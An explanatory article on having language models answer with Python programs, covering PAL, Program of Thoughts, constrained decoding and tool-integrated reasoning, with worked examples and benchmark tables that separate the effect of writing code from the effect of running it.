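# Program generation as a constraint on language model output, and its effect on reasoning

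## What it means for a language model to answer with a program

A large language model is software that writes text, including computer programs. Program generation here means having a model answer a question with a short program instead of a paragraph. An interpreter usually runs the program, and whatever the program prints becomes the answer. Researchers began doing this around 2022, starting with school arithmetic written in the programming language Python, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI now offer it as an ordinary feature of their models. Developers also ask models for other fixed formats, most often JSON, a notation for labelled data that other software can read.

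Each of these requests restricts what the model may write. Some researchers think a model reasons more carefully when it must write a program than when it can ramble. They may be right, but this is hard to test because a program differs from a paragraph in several ways at once, and a better score does not show which difference caused the improvement.

### How a model produces text

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each one comes from a fixed vocabulary. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) puts the vocabulary of the Llama 3 model at 128,000 tokens and that of Gemma 3 at 262,000. At every step the model takes in all the text so far, the question included, and gives each token in the vocabulary a score. A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score z_i, its probability is

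p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token by some rule, adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. Under greedy decoding the rule is to take the likeliest token every time. Otherwise the software draws at random, and likelier tokens come up more often. The rule alone can change the output a good deal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with the prompt "Once upon a time": greedy decoding leads to a girl in a small village, and looser sampling from the same model leads to rivers that run backwards.

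When a model writes "132" after "93 + 39 =", it produces the digits with the same scoring it uses for every other word, without using a calculator. The digits are usually right for small numbers.

Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes in ordinary language before its answer. The name comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). In the original method, a researcher puts a few solved problems in the prompt, each with its working, and the model solves a new problem in the same way. Many current models write such reasoning without being asked, in a separate thinking section before the reply. The working helps because each intermediate result, such as "132", becomes part of the text that the model takes in at the next step, so one long problem becomes several short ones. Mistakes are carried forward in the same way. *Complex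 Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the written steps may not faithfully record the computation that led to the answer.

An interpreter, such as Python's, is far simpler than a language model. It is ordinary software that runs a program exactly as written. It adds seven-digit numbers as reliably as two-digit ones and gives the same result every time, whatever the numbers stand for.

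### One problem in three formats

Here is a small problem, adapted from one that Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, use to introduce arithmetic written as Python. A bakery bakes 200 loaves. It sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and a grocery store returns 6 unsold ones. How many loaves does the bakery have left? A model might answer in prose:

> The bakery sold 93 + 39 = 132 loaves. That leaves 200 − 132 = 68. With the 6 returned loaves it has 74.

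It might answer in JSON, in a layout like the one in OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers:

```json
{
  "steps": [
    {"explanation": "Add up the loaves sold.", "output": "93 + 39 = 132"},
    {"explanation": "Subtract them from the loaves baked.", "output": "200 - 132 = 68"},
    {"explanation": "Add the returned loaves.", "output": "68 + 6 = 74"}
  ],
  "final_answer": 74
}
```

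Or it might answer in Python:

```python
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold + returned
print(answer)
```

In the Python version, the model writes only which numbers to combine and how, and the interpreter computes the result, so the number 74 appears nowhere in the program. In the prose and JSON versions, the model has to generate 74 itself, token by token. The JSON splits the prose into labelled parts, but the model still does the same sums by the same process.

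The form of an answer (prose, JSON, Python), what performs the calculations, and how the form is enforced are three separate matters. A developer who wants JSON can ask for it in the prompt, which is a format instruction, but the model may not comply. Anthropic's developer guide *Structured outputs* lists broken syntax and missing fields among the errors that can occur even with careful prompting. Constrained decoding is stricter. At each step, software determines which tokens a grammar (a formal set of rules for valid output) allows next, and sets the probability of all others to zero. In the example from *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025), only a quotation mark or a closing brace may follow an opening brace.

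Enforcement also varies in strictness. OpenAI's older JSON mode guarantees only valid JSON, while a newer feature guarantees that the output follows the developer's own schema, which lists the fields the answer must contain. The reply `{"loaves": 74}` would satisfy JSON mode but fail a schema that requires "steps" and "final_answer". Neither feature checks the number, so a final answer of 62 would pass just as 74 would. According to *Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), masking tokens restricts what the decoder can output but doesn't guarantee that a generated program is correct.

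Program generation is often a constraint only in a loose sense, because nothing forces the model to write a program. Gao and colleagues, for example, put a few worked programs in the prompt and let the model continue in that style.

That leaves execution. Python on a page does nothing until something runs it, and that something need not be an interpreter. The model can go through its own program line by line and write down what it would print. *Chain of Code* (2023) describes a system that mixes the two: an interpreter runs the lines that can run, and the model simulates the rest. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, give the distinction a clean form. They call the written reasoning a trace, whether it is prose or code, and they call whatever turns the trace into an answer an executor. Writing x for the question, z for the trace and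 y for the answer, the two stages combine as

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes a particular trace, and the second is the probability that the executor gets answer y from that trace. When an interpreter runs the program, the second factor is 1 for the program's output and 0 for any other answer. When the model is the executor, the second factor can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Using an interpreter therefore removes the uncertainty from the second factor but doesn't change the first.

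| Arrangement | Form | Enforcement | Executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | Prose | None | The model |
| JSON on request | JSON | Format instruction | The model |
| JSON under a schema | JSON | Constrained decoding | The model |
| Code that the model simulates | Python | Instruction or examples | The model |
| Program-aided reasoning | Python | Instruction or examples | An interpreter |

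Comparing the top row (prose) with the bottom row (programs that run) changes both the form of the answer and the executor, so a difference in results cannot be attributed to either one alone.

### The claim and five explanations for it

In *Code to Think, Think to Code*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) make one of the strongest claims for code as an aid to reasoning. They say that code enforces logical decomposition, gives reasoning a path that can be verified by running it, and allows checks at run time. At least five explanations could lie behind such a claim. They are compatible with one another but lead to different predictions.

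**Code leaves fewer ways to phrase a solution.** Tong and colleagues illustrate this with dynamic programming, a technique that solves a large problem from the stored answers to smaller ones. The rule linking large cases to small ones, the starting values and the final query determine the answer, and the rest is surface variation. Two programs for the task may differ in their variable names and layout, but two prose solutions may differ in many more ways. For example, one may describe filling in a table and another working back from the target. They write this as U_N = U_C + η, where U_N is the surface variation of prose, U_C is that of code, and η is the extra variation in prose, which by assumption carries no information about the answer. If the extra variation hinders the model, it should do better when prose is replaced with code and the model still executes the steps itself. Finding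 no difference would count against this explanation. A gain would support it, but could also arise because code brought better steps. To check, an experimenter could reword the programs as prose with their steps unchanged. If the reworded versions did just as well, phrasing was not the cause.

**The decoder blocks bad outputs.** Under greedy decoding, blocking can only change answers that would have broken the grammar. If a model's unconstrained answer already obeys the grammar, every token in it was legal, so constrained decoding produces the same answer. An experimenter can run the same prompts with and without blocking and see where the scores differ. If accuracy rises because previously unreadable answers can now be read, blocking has repaired the formatting. It has improved reasoning only if the newly legal answers are right more often than the same model's answers in free prose, where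 formatting can't spoil them. A fall in accuracy would count against the explanation outright. Some current products don't constrain the reasoning at all. Anthropic, for example, applies the grammar to the model's direct output but not to its thinking section.

**Writing code forces the problem into steps.** A programmer has to name the quantities and decide what happens to each. Chain of thought also proceeds in steps, so the claim must be that code produces better ones, with fewer mistakes in setting up the problem. Gao and colleagues print a prose answer to the bakery problem that does every sum correctly but comes out at 62 because it subtracts the 6 returned loaves instead of adding them. A program with the line `answer = baked - sold - returned` would also print 62, since an interpreter runs a wrong program faithfully, as Cai and colleagues point out. To test this explanation, one would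 ignore the arithmetic and count the set-up mistakes in prose and in code on the same problems. Fewer set-up mistakes in code would support it. If the set-up mistakes stayed level and only the calculation mistakes disappeared, the interpreter would explain the improvement.

**The interpreter executes operations without mistakes.** *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes how a model working only in prose must both break the problem down and carry out the operations. With an interpreter, the model only breaks the problem down. The clean test of this explanation is to have Python run a program and the model simulate the same program. The explanation holds if Python is more accurate and its advantage grows with larger numbers and more steps. It fails for a given kind of problem if the two are equally accurate, which should happen on easy problems. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes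 a model that runs code for large numbers and long calculations but answers simple arithmetic directly, so it would probably solve the bakery problem without Python.

**Errors become visible, and the model can repair them.** If the last line of the program misspells `sold` as `sould`, Python stops and reports that no such name exists. Nothing would flag the same misspelling in a paragraph. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares the resulting cycle to the way a human programmer writes code, runs it, reads the error and revises. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* advertises that a model can keep rewriting failed code until it runs. But code that runs can still be wrong, as with the program that subtracts the returned loaves. Repair also gives the model extra attempts, so a fair test compares runs that get the error messages with runs that get the same number of fresh tries without them. The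 messages are shown to help only if the first group does better. Gao and colleagues ran each program once, so repair cannot explain their result. Constrained decoding can prevent some of these errors from being written at all. The method of Zhang and colleagues keeps a list of the names that exist at each point and blocks all others, which would have ruled out `sould`.

### Why questions about images are a harder test

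The bakery problem stated the numbers 200, 93, 39 and 6, so the model only had to copy them into the program. If the question instead came with a photograph of the shelves and asked how many more loaves are on the top shelf than on the bottom one, the program would be even shorter.

```python
top = count("loaf", top_shelf)
bottom = count("loaf", bottom_shelf)
print(top - bottom)
```

The hard part is getting the two numbers to subtract, since nobody has written them down. The program gets them from `count`, which stands here for a vision module, a ready-made model such as an object detector that a program can call. Something must also have found the shelves. ViperGPT, an early system, works roughly this way, and *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes its code as a structured interface for coordinating outside tools. Other systems have the program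 work on the image itself. With OpenAI's tool, a model can write Python that crops, zooms or rotates a picture, or reads individual pixels. The code can determine a pixel's exact colour by itself, but after it crops a picture, a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, still has to interpret the result.

This weakens two of the explanations. The interpreter's precision applies only to the last line of the shelf program, so if the detector misses a loaf hidden behind another, the program will return a precise but wrong answer. Python won't raise an error either, because 11 is as valid a count as 12.

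When a visual program beats an end-to-end model, which goes from image and question to answer without a separate program, there is a possible explanation that didn't apply to school arithmetic: the program's detector may simply be better at counting objects. To credit the program, an experimenter has to give the detector's counts to a model that answers in prose and check whether the program still does better. The experimenter can also replace the detector's counts with correct ones supplied by a person. Any errors that disappear came from the detector, and the rest come from the program.

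## PAL and Program of Thoughts: arithmetic written as Python

School arithmetic problems don't require a model to read numbers off an image. In November 2022, two research groups published nearly the same method for solving them. Gao and colleagues called theirs PAL, short for program-aided language models. The method's other common name, Program of Thoughts, comes from *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022).

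### From worked examples to an answer

In PAL, the researcher writes a prompt containing a handful of word problems, each solved by a short Python program. In one of them Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, so the program stores 23 as `money_initial`, calculates the cost of the bagels and subtracts it. The prompt omits the final answers because running the programs will produce them. The new problem goes at the end, and the model continues the pattern by writing a program for it. A script runs that program once in Python and takes the result as the answer, without returning it to the model. The model writes a new program for every problem (per-instance program synthesis), even when two problems differ only in their numbers.

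Program of Thoughts follows the same sequence with some additions. Its programs can call SymPy, a Python library for algebra, so the model can write an equation with an unknown interest rate and have the library solve it. On multiple-choice questions, the model can take the program's result and complete a last step in prose. For example, if the program calculates that two trains meet 2.05 hours after 11 a.m., the model converts that to a clock time and picks the matching option.

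The method also works when the prompt gives only an instruction and no solved problems. The model then sometimes writes its reasoning in comments, lines beginning with # that Python ignores. Chen and colleagues discouraged this by subtracting 2 from the score of the # token. Under softmax, this multiplies the token's odds by e^−2, or about 0.14, whereas constrained decoding would have set its probability to zero.

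Gao and colleagues reused the example problems from earlier chain-of-thought prompts wherever they could, so that only the format of the solutions changed. Chen and colleagues wrote 10 to 20 examples per dataset and used a small validation set to choose the best four to eight, so some of their gain over prose solutions may come from the selection. With Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, PAL scored 72.0% on grade-school math problems and Program of Thoughts scored 71.6%.

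### A sum with seven-digit numbers

In one problem that Gao and colleagues used, a green basket of food costs $25 and a red one $18, and a customer who buys three of each gets $2 off every red basket. Using chain of thought, Codex correctly answered $123. The researchers then asked the same question with the price of a green basket raised to $9,412,763.

This time Codex wrote that three baskets of each kind cost $28,238,280 before the discount. The correct figure is $28,238,343. It then took off 18 × 2 = 36 dollars for the discount, although with the smaller price it had correctly taken off 6. Its final answer was $28,238,244. A program in PAL's style would look like this:

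```python
green_price = 9412763
red_price = 18
baskets_each = 3
discount = 2
green_total = baskets_each * green_price
red_total = baskets_each * (red_price - discount)
print(green_total + red_total)
```

Python prints the correct answer, 28238337. But an interpreter would have prevented only one of the two mistakes. If the model had put the wrong discount of 36 into its program, Python would have printed 28238307.

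Most of the failures were simpler than this one. Gao and colleagues compared 25 pairs of prose solutions by hand. In 16 pairs, the reasoning was nearly identical for small and large numbers, which suggests that the errors were in the arithmetic.

### What the 2022 experiments found

The main test was GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, including 1,319 test questions. Gao and colleagues also built GSM-Hard, which replaces one number in each test question with a random number of up to seven digits. Other tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks for language models. All figures below are for Codex.

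| Task | Answer only | Chain of thought | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.7% | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| GSM-Hard | 5.0% | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| Positions of coloured objects | 75.7% | 86.3% | 95.1% |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 71.1% | 79.2% | 93.3% |
| Working out dates | 49.9% | 64.8% | 76.2% |
| Counting objects of one kind | 37.6% | 73.0% | 96.7% |
| Repeating words to instruction | 81.3% | 68.8% | 90.6% |

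PAL's lead over chain of thought grows from 6.4 points on GSM8K to 38.1 on GSM-Hard, as one would expect if the benefit comes from error-free execution. Putting large numbers into the worked examples barely helped chain of thought, raising its accuracy from 23.3% to 23.8%.

The coloured-object questions involve little arithmetic, but they require keeping track of objects. A program can find what lies to the right of a stress ball by looking up the next item in a list. As the row of objects got longer, chain of thought became less accurate, while PAL stayed close to 100%. The word-repeating task is weaker evidence because it has only 32 questions, of which PAL answered 29 correctly and chain of thought 22.

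GSM-Hard's answer key could contain mistakes, because Gao and colleagues produced most of the answers by rerunning PAL programs that had solved the original questions, this time with larger numbers. A program that had reached the original answer by luck would then have given a wrong one. They checked 25 programs and found none like that. The larger numbers can also make a question impossible. One asks how many yellow cars are at a rink that has 75 cars in total, 9,318,738 of them red, and the arithmetic gives −46,593,607. *MARIO* (2024) argues that such questions favour methods that run code without checking whether the result is sensible. Its own system, which checks results in prose, lost marks for declining to give impossible answers.

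Financial reports are a better test, because large numbers occur in them naturally. On FinQA, a set of questions about such reports, Chen and colleagues measured 40.4% for chain of thought and 64.5% for Program of Thoughts. They accepted prose answers that were off by up to a tenth of a percent, so rounding doesn't explain the gap. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested later models including GPT-4o, found that they still made more arithmetic errors in prose as the numbers in grade-school problems grew.

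### Taking PAL apart

Gao and colleagues changed one part of PAL at a time and retested it on GSM8K. Each change is relevant to one proposed explanation for why programs help.

| Change to PAL | GSM8K accuracy | Explanation it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | |
| The model gives the program's result | 23.2% | Execution without mistakes |
| The program is a single expression | 47.8% | Breaking the problem into steps |
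| Single letters replace meaningful names | 59.0% | Fewer ways to phrase a solution |
| Single letters, plus comments in English | 69.0% | Fewer ways to phrase a solution |

Replacing the interpreter with the model lowered accuracy by almost 49 points, to just above the level reached by answering with no working. Gao and colleagues concluded that the main benefit comes from the interpreter. The experiment supports that, but the model had to give its answer straight after the code, without writing down any intermediate values. In the bakery problem, that would mean producing 74 without first writing 132, whereas chain of thought can write 132 first. The low score therefore can't show that code is a worse form of reasoning than prose. Tong and colleagues later compared three routes to an answer to separate the effect of writing code from the effect of running it.

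The single-expression result is easier to interpret because Python evaluates one long expression as accurately as six short lines, so the 24-point loss must come from mistakes in the set-up. Chen and colleagues saw a similar fall, to 45.8%, when they asked for an equation instead of a program. Writing a solution in steps clearly helps, but neither group counted set-up mistakes in both prose and code, so the result can't show that steps in code are better than steps in prose.

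Replacing variable names with single letters lowered accuracy below the 63.1% that chain of thought scored in the same comparison, even though names don't affect how Python runs a program. Adding comments recovered most of the loss. Chen and colleagues found a similar drop, from 71.6% to 60.2%. If code helped only by removing uninformative wording, single letters should have done no harm. So at least some of the ordinary language in a program is useful to the model, probably because a name like `money_initial` ties a number to the thing it counts. Single letters may also have hurt accuracy because they were unfamiliar to Codex, which had learned from code with mostly meaningful names.

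Chen and colleagues also used a calculator to correct the arithmetic in ordinary chain-of-thought answers. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% for Program of Thoughts. If Program of Thoughts did better only because the interpreter handles the arithmetic, the calculator should have closed the gap. They attribute the shortfall to applying the calculator as a rigid step afterwards, which missed many of the calculations. That may be right, but the remaining gap of about 6 points could also come from Program of Thoughts setting up the problems better.

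PAL also depends on how well the model can program. With text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model, PAL scored 8.6% and chain of thought 26.5%. PAL led by 19 points with text-davinci-002 but by only 4.5 with text-davinci-003, because the newer model was much better at chain of thought.

### When the program is wrong

When Python does the arithmetic, nearly all the remaining mistakes are in how the program sets up the problem, such as subtracting the bakery's returned loaves instead of adding them. Chen and colleagues examined 198 answers marked wrong on another set of financial questions. Of these, 47% used the wrong figures in a correct formula, 33% used the right figures in a wrong formula, and 15% had both wrong. The remaining 5% were actually correct.

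Code may even make some of these mistakes more likely. GSM-Plus, a test set from 2024, alters GSM8K problems in eight ways. Kutakh (2026) reports in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* that changing the numbers lowered accuracy by 11.8% for program-based models and 14.0% for chain of thought. But adding irrelevant information lowered it by 40.6% to 43.9% for program-based models and 31.8% to 39.4% for chain of thought. Kutakh suggests that a model reasoning in prose can still recover from a bad start, whereas an interpreter carries out a bad formula to the end. That is plausible, though recovery is far from certain, as the prose answer of 62 loaves shows.

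Running code can also hide evidence of an error. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was counting arrangements up to symmetry and arrived, in prose, at 2420/32 = 75.625. A count can't be a fraction, so an earlier step had to be wrong. The model then wrote a program to check its work, but it copied the same faulty assumptions into the program and rounded the result down. The program returned 75, which the model gave as its answer. The correct answer was 88. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (Hwang, Lee and Kang, 2026) describes a related failure, in which a model gets a sum wrong in prose and then writes the wrong value into its next program as a constant.

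Letting the model see intermediate results doesn't necessarily help. Kutakh tested step-by-step coding, in which the model writes a program one piece at a time and reads each piece's output before writing the next. In one problem, the model had to work out how long Mike spends each week answering his three pen pals. Each sends him two five-page letters, and he writes a page in six minutes, so the answer is 3 hours. Step-by-step coding gave 6 hours on all eight attempts, apparently because it counted the letters he received as well as those he wrote. Each piece of code ran correctly, so no error message alerted the model to the mistake. Chain of thought and PAL both got the problem right every time.

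### Grade-school problems in 2026

The advantage of code on grade-school problems shrank as models improved. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on GSM8K, it scored 92.0% reasoning in prose and 97.2% writing programs. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, the scores were 97.0% and 97.4%.

Kutakh repeated the comparison in 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5, an inexpensive Anthropic model. The problems came from GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K questions. The model solved 1,000 pairs, each an original question and a modified one.

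| Method | Original | Modified | Right on the original, wrong on the modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 pairs |
| PAL | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 pairs |
| Step-by-step coding | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 pairs |

Kutakh expected PAL to handle the changes best, but it handled them worst. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.096), and they are less reliable than the sample of 1,000 suggests because many pairs share an original question. PAL failed nine of the eleven variants of one question about corn and cannoli, while chain of thought failed two, so this question may account for about 7 of the 13 pairs by which the two methods differ in the last column. GSM-Symbolic was also public before the model's training ended, which could have helped prose more than code, because a model that remembers an answer must still write a program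 to produce it.

The results show no benefit from Python, though they don't establish that prose is better. The likely reason Python didn't help, given by Kutakh, is that the model now does arithmetic of this size reliably by itself.

When scores are this close to 100%, mistakes in the test also matter. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) estimates that about 5% of GSM8K questions are faulty. *KisMATH* (2025) took 1,000 questions, examined those where the answer from OpenAI's o3 model differed from the answer key, and found 11 wrong answers in the key and 9 ambiguous questions. GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned version of the test, keeps 1,209 of the 1,319 questions, according to *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026).

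One question that all three of Kutakh's methods failed looks like a case of this. Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long. Her flowers are 12 inches wide, she must leave 1.5 feet between plants, she already owns 17, and each new one costs $6. The answer key's $342 comes from dividing 111 by 1.5, which ignores the width of the flowers. The model's usual answer, about $162, allows 2.5 feet per plant. Strictly, no gap is needed after the last plant, so 45 plants fit the bed exactly and the new ones cost $168. Kutakh treats the error as a failure of understanding but allows that the wording may be to blame. Differences of less than a point aren't reliable on a test that contains such questions.

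### Training models to use Python

An interpreter can still help with harder mathematics, and researchers now train models to call one in the middle of their reasoning, a method known as tool-integrated reasoning. The model alternates between prose and short programs, reading each program's result before it continues.

Giving a model access to Python can lower its accuracy even when it hardly uses it. Cheng and colleagues tested two Qwen3 "thinking" models, open models that write a long chain of thought before they answer, on BeyondAIME, a set of competition problems. With Python available, the model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) fell from 66.0% to 58.0%, and the one with 4 billion fell from 54.3% to 50.3%. They averaged 0.00 and 0.07 Python calls per attempt, too few for bad programs to explain the losses, so the change in the prompt must have disturbed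 the reasoning.

Training reversed the result. Cheng and colleagues first trained the models to imitate solutions from a stronger model that often used Python, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

| BeyondAIME accuracy | 4-billion model | 30-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, without Python | 54.3% | 65.9% |
| After training, without Python | 58.5% | 71.0% |
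| After training, with Python | 71.3% | 82.5% |

Each of the last two rows compares a trained model with and without Python, which adds 12.8 points in one row and 11.5 in the other. A model that has learned to rely on a tool might do unusually badly without it, which would inflate these figures. This happened in an earlier trial, where the 4-billion-parameter model trained only on solutions that used Python and its score without the tool dropped to 34.1%. It kept writing programs and making up their outputs, and in 44% of attempts it ran out of space before finishing. Mixing prose solutions into the training data fixed most of this problem, and the final models do better on this test without Python than they did before training.

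*AgentMath* (2025) used a different check, giving prose its own full course of training on an 8-billion-parameter model. After 1,600 steps of reinforcement learning in prose, the model scored 68.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and 57.5% on the 2025 one. The version that used code scored 76.2% and 67.5% after 440 steps, with shorter answers.

Hwang and colleagues went further, training a model to write one short plan and then do everything else in code. The 4-billion-parameter version averaged 78.1% on five sets of competition problems. ASTER-4B, which has the same starting model and similar training but mixes prose and code throughout, averaged 73.8%, though the margins of error, about 4.5 points either way, overlap. After learning only to imitate the format, Hwang's model averaged 48.1%, compared with 65.0% for the original model in prose. Reinforcement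 learning then raised the average to 78.1%.

The same experiments provide some evidence on whether models can repair failed programs. When the first program failed with an error, the code-centred model still reached the correct answer about two times in three, and ASTER-4B about half the time. After five failures in a row, these rates were 33.3% and 18.5%. Both models can recover from errors, but it is less clear whether the error messages helped, because there was no comparison group without them and the two models may have failed on different problems.

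These models use Python for more than sums. Cheng and colleagues had another model label the purpose of the code in correct solutions, and plain calculation was less common than trying small cases to find a pattern or searching through many possibilities. A problem from the 2026 AIME that Hwang and colleagues discuss shows the second kind of use. It asks how many whole numbers up to 100 equal a + b + ab for two different positive whole numbers a and b. Their model had Python try the pairs, which takes only a few lines:

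```python
found = set()
for a in range(1, 100):
    for b in range(a + 1, 100):
        if a + b + a * b <= 100:
            found.add(a + b + a * b)
print(len(found))
```

The program prints 70. Doing the same search in prose would mean working through 137 pairs and crossing out the repeats. A shorter solution is to add 1 to the expression, which gives (a + 1)(b + 1). The number plus 1 must therefore be composite and not the square of a prime, which leaves 74 − 4 = 70 numbers. A model with an interpreter can get the answer without noticing this factorization.

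## Code that nothing runs: separating the language from the interpreter

When Gao and colleagues removed the interpreter from PAL, its accuracy fell sharply, but the model had no space to write down intermediate values. A fairer test would let the model work through its program at length, as it can in prose. Tong and colleagues presented such a test in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

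### Three routes to an answer

In the prose route, the prompt forbids code, and the model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. In the simulated route, the model writes a Python function, works through it in words and predicts what it will return. In the executed route, Python runs that same function. The model does the execution in both the prose and simulated routes, which differ in the form of the written reasoning, while the simulated and executed routes differ only in whether the model or Python runs the function.

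Here is a small problem of the kind they used. Cross out letters from PLANET and from PLATE until the same string remains. How long can that string be? The answer is 4, for PLAT or PLAE, and a program can find it by filling in a table:

```python
def solution():
    a, b = "PLANET", "PLATE"
    table = [[0] * (len(b) + 1) for _ in range(len(a) + 1)]
    for i in range(len(a)):
        for j in range(len(b)):
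            if a[i] == b[j]:
                table[i+1][j+1] = table[i][j] + 1
            else:
                table[i+1][j+1] = max(table[i][j+1], table[i+1][j])
    return table[-1][-1]
```

The loops fill 30 cells, which Python does almost instantly. A model simulating the program has to produce the 30 values one at a time, and an error in one can make all the later values wrong. If both words were twice as long, there would be 120 cells.

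The 40 tasks came from two existing test sets, CLRS-30 and NP-Hard-Eval, and a third that the researchers built. They cover arithmetic, sorting, string matching, geometry, paths through networks and optimisation, and each has an answer that software can check. Six models attempted 1,113 distinct problems under three random seeds, giving 20,034 comparisons of the three routes. The models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Codestral, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

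| Route | Accuracy | Change from the row above | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 17.21% | | |
| Code that the model simulates | 17.37% | +0.15 points | −0.30 to +0.61 |
| The same code run in Python | 48.84% | +31.47 points | +29.20 to +33.71 |

The first interval is narrow, allowing a benefit of at most about 0.6 points from writing code on this mix of tasks. No individual model gained or lost much either. The change from prose to simulated code ranged from −1.2 points for GPT-4o mini to +0.8 for Codestral, a model that specialises in code.

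### Where the 31 points come from

The simulated and executed routes use the same program, so every attempt falls into one of four groups. Tong and colleagues report two of them, and the other two can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Simulation right | Simulation wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python right | 15.76% | 33.08% | 48.84% |
| Python wrong, or the program failed | 1.61% | 49.55% | 51.16% |
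| Total | 17.37% | 82.63% | 100% |

The 15.76% counts toward both routes' accuracies, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves 33.08 − 1.61 = 31.47 points.

The same gap can be written in terms of how often the model slips. Let C be the event that running the program gives the right answer, e the chance that the simulation is wrong when C holds, and r the chance that it is right when C fails. Then

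gap = P(C) · e − P(not C) · r

From the table, e is 33.08/48.84, or about 68%, and r is 1.61/51.16, or about 3%. So even when the model had written a correct program, it worked out the wrong result about two times in three. Simulation could beat Python only if the model often reached the right answer despite a bad program, and it rarely did. Even 3% is a generous estimate, because it includes programs that crashed. The model may also have sometimes answered from the question alone, since nothing forces it to follow its own program.

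That last possibility could also explain why prose and simulated code tied. If a model writes a program and then reasons much as it would have anyway, the two methods will score alike whether or not following the program would help. The experiment measures the effect of asking a model for a program, which may differ from the effect of the model following one.

An interpreter can't help when the program itself is faulty, as it was in 51% of attempts. Among failed runs, about 70% finished normally but returned a wrong answer, 12% crashed, 9% had syntax errors and 9% exceeded the time limit.

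### Prose as code plus noise

Tong and colleagues also argue mathematically about the form of the trace, building on their idea that prose is code plus extra variation in wording. Their argument is the most precise statement so far of the view that code helps by leaving fewer ways to express a solution.

They split each trace into B, the content that determines the answer, and U, the wording. In the PLANET program, B would hold the rule for filling in a cell, the starting zeros and the request for the last cell. U would hold details such as the variable names. Both B and U are lists of numbers. The correct answer Y is a weighted sum of the numbers in B, plus random noise ε:

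Y = θ·B + ε

A simple reader h stands in for the language model. It also takes a weighted sum, but it may give some weight v to the wording:

h = a·B + v·U

The reader's risk is its average squared error. Since the wording is unrelated to the content and to the noise, the risk splits into two parts:

R(h) = R_core(a) + E[(v·U)²]

The first part depends only on how the reader uses the content, so it is the same for code and prose. The second is the penalty for paying attention to wording. Since the wording of prose is U_N = U_C + η, with the extra variation η unrelated to U_C, the two penalties differ by

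R_N(h) − R_C(h) = E[(v·η)²] ≥ 0

An average of squares can't be negative, so no reader of this kind has a higher risk on code than on prose.

Suppose there is one feature of wording, with variance 1 in code and 4 in prose. A reader that gives it a weight of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.25 on code and 1 on prose. The best reader gives it no weight and incurs no penalty on either, so the theorem establishes only that code is no worse than prose. The theorem doesn't specify how much weight a real language model gives to wording, so it is consistent with the measured tie but would have been equally consistent with a 20-point lead for code.

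The argument also depends heavily on its assumptions. The first is that code and prose share the same B, which rules out from the start that writing code leads to better steps or that a program leaves out something the prose would have kept. The second is that wording carries no information about the answer, although PAL lost accuracy when single letters replaced its variable names. The third is that the same reader, with the same weights, reads both kinds of trace, but a language model may have learned to read prose and code quite differently.

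A supplementary remark, that irrelevant features make learning harder, doesn't distinguish code from prose either. With p features, n training examples and noise of variance σ², the extra error of ordinary least squares is σ²p/(n − p − 1). Code and prose have the same number of features in this model, so they have the same extra error.

The researchers then tested the idea on real models by having a model translate its programs into prose and giving the translation to a model along with the question. Across three models, they found no significant difference between the translations and reasoning originally written in prose. Claude Haiku 4.5 did score lower with translated code (52.0%) than with original prose (56.5%), and it scored 39.0% with the question alone. In a smaller run where the translator had no worked examples, the translations scored 13.3 points below the original prose, so part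 of the deficit probably comes from poor translation. These results don't suggest that the programs had better content than the prose.

### How far the result reaches

A program can solve these tasks, so they are a natural place to look for an advantage of code, but they are also where an interpreter can help most. The size of code's advantage depends heavily on the task.

| Kind of task | Problems | Prose | Simulated | Executed |
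|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (3 tasks) | 180 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| Binary search (1) | 35 | 22.4% | 28.6% | 32.9% |
| Steps grow in line with the input (4) | 135 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Steps grow with its square (16) | 297 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| NP-hard problems (6) | 360 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| The remaining tasks (10) | 106 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

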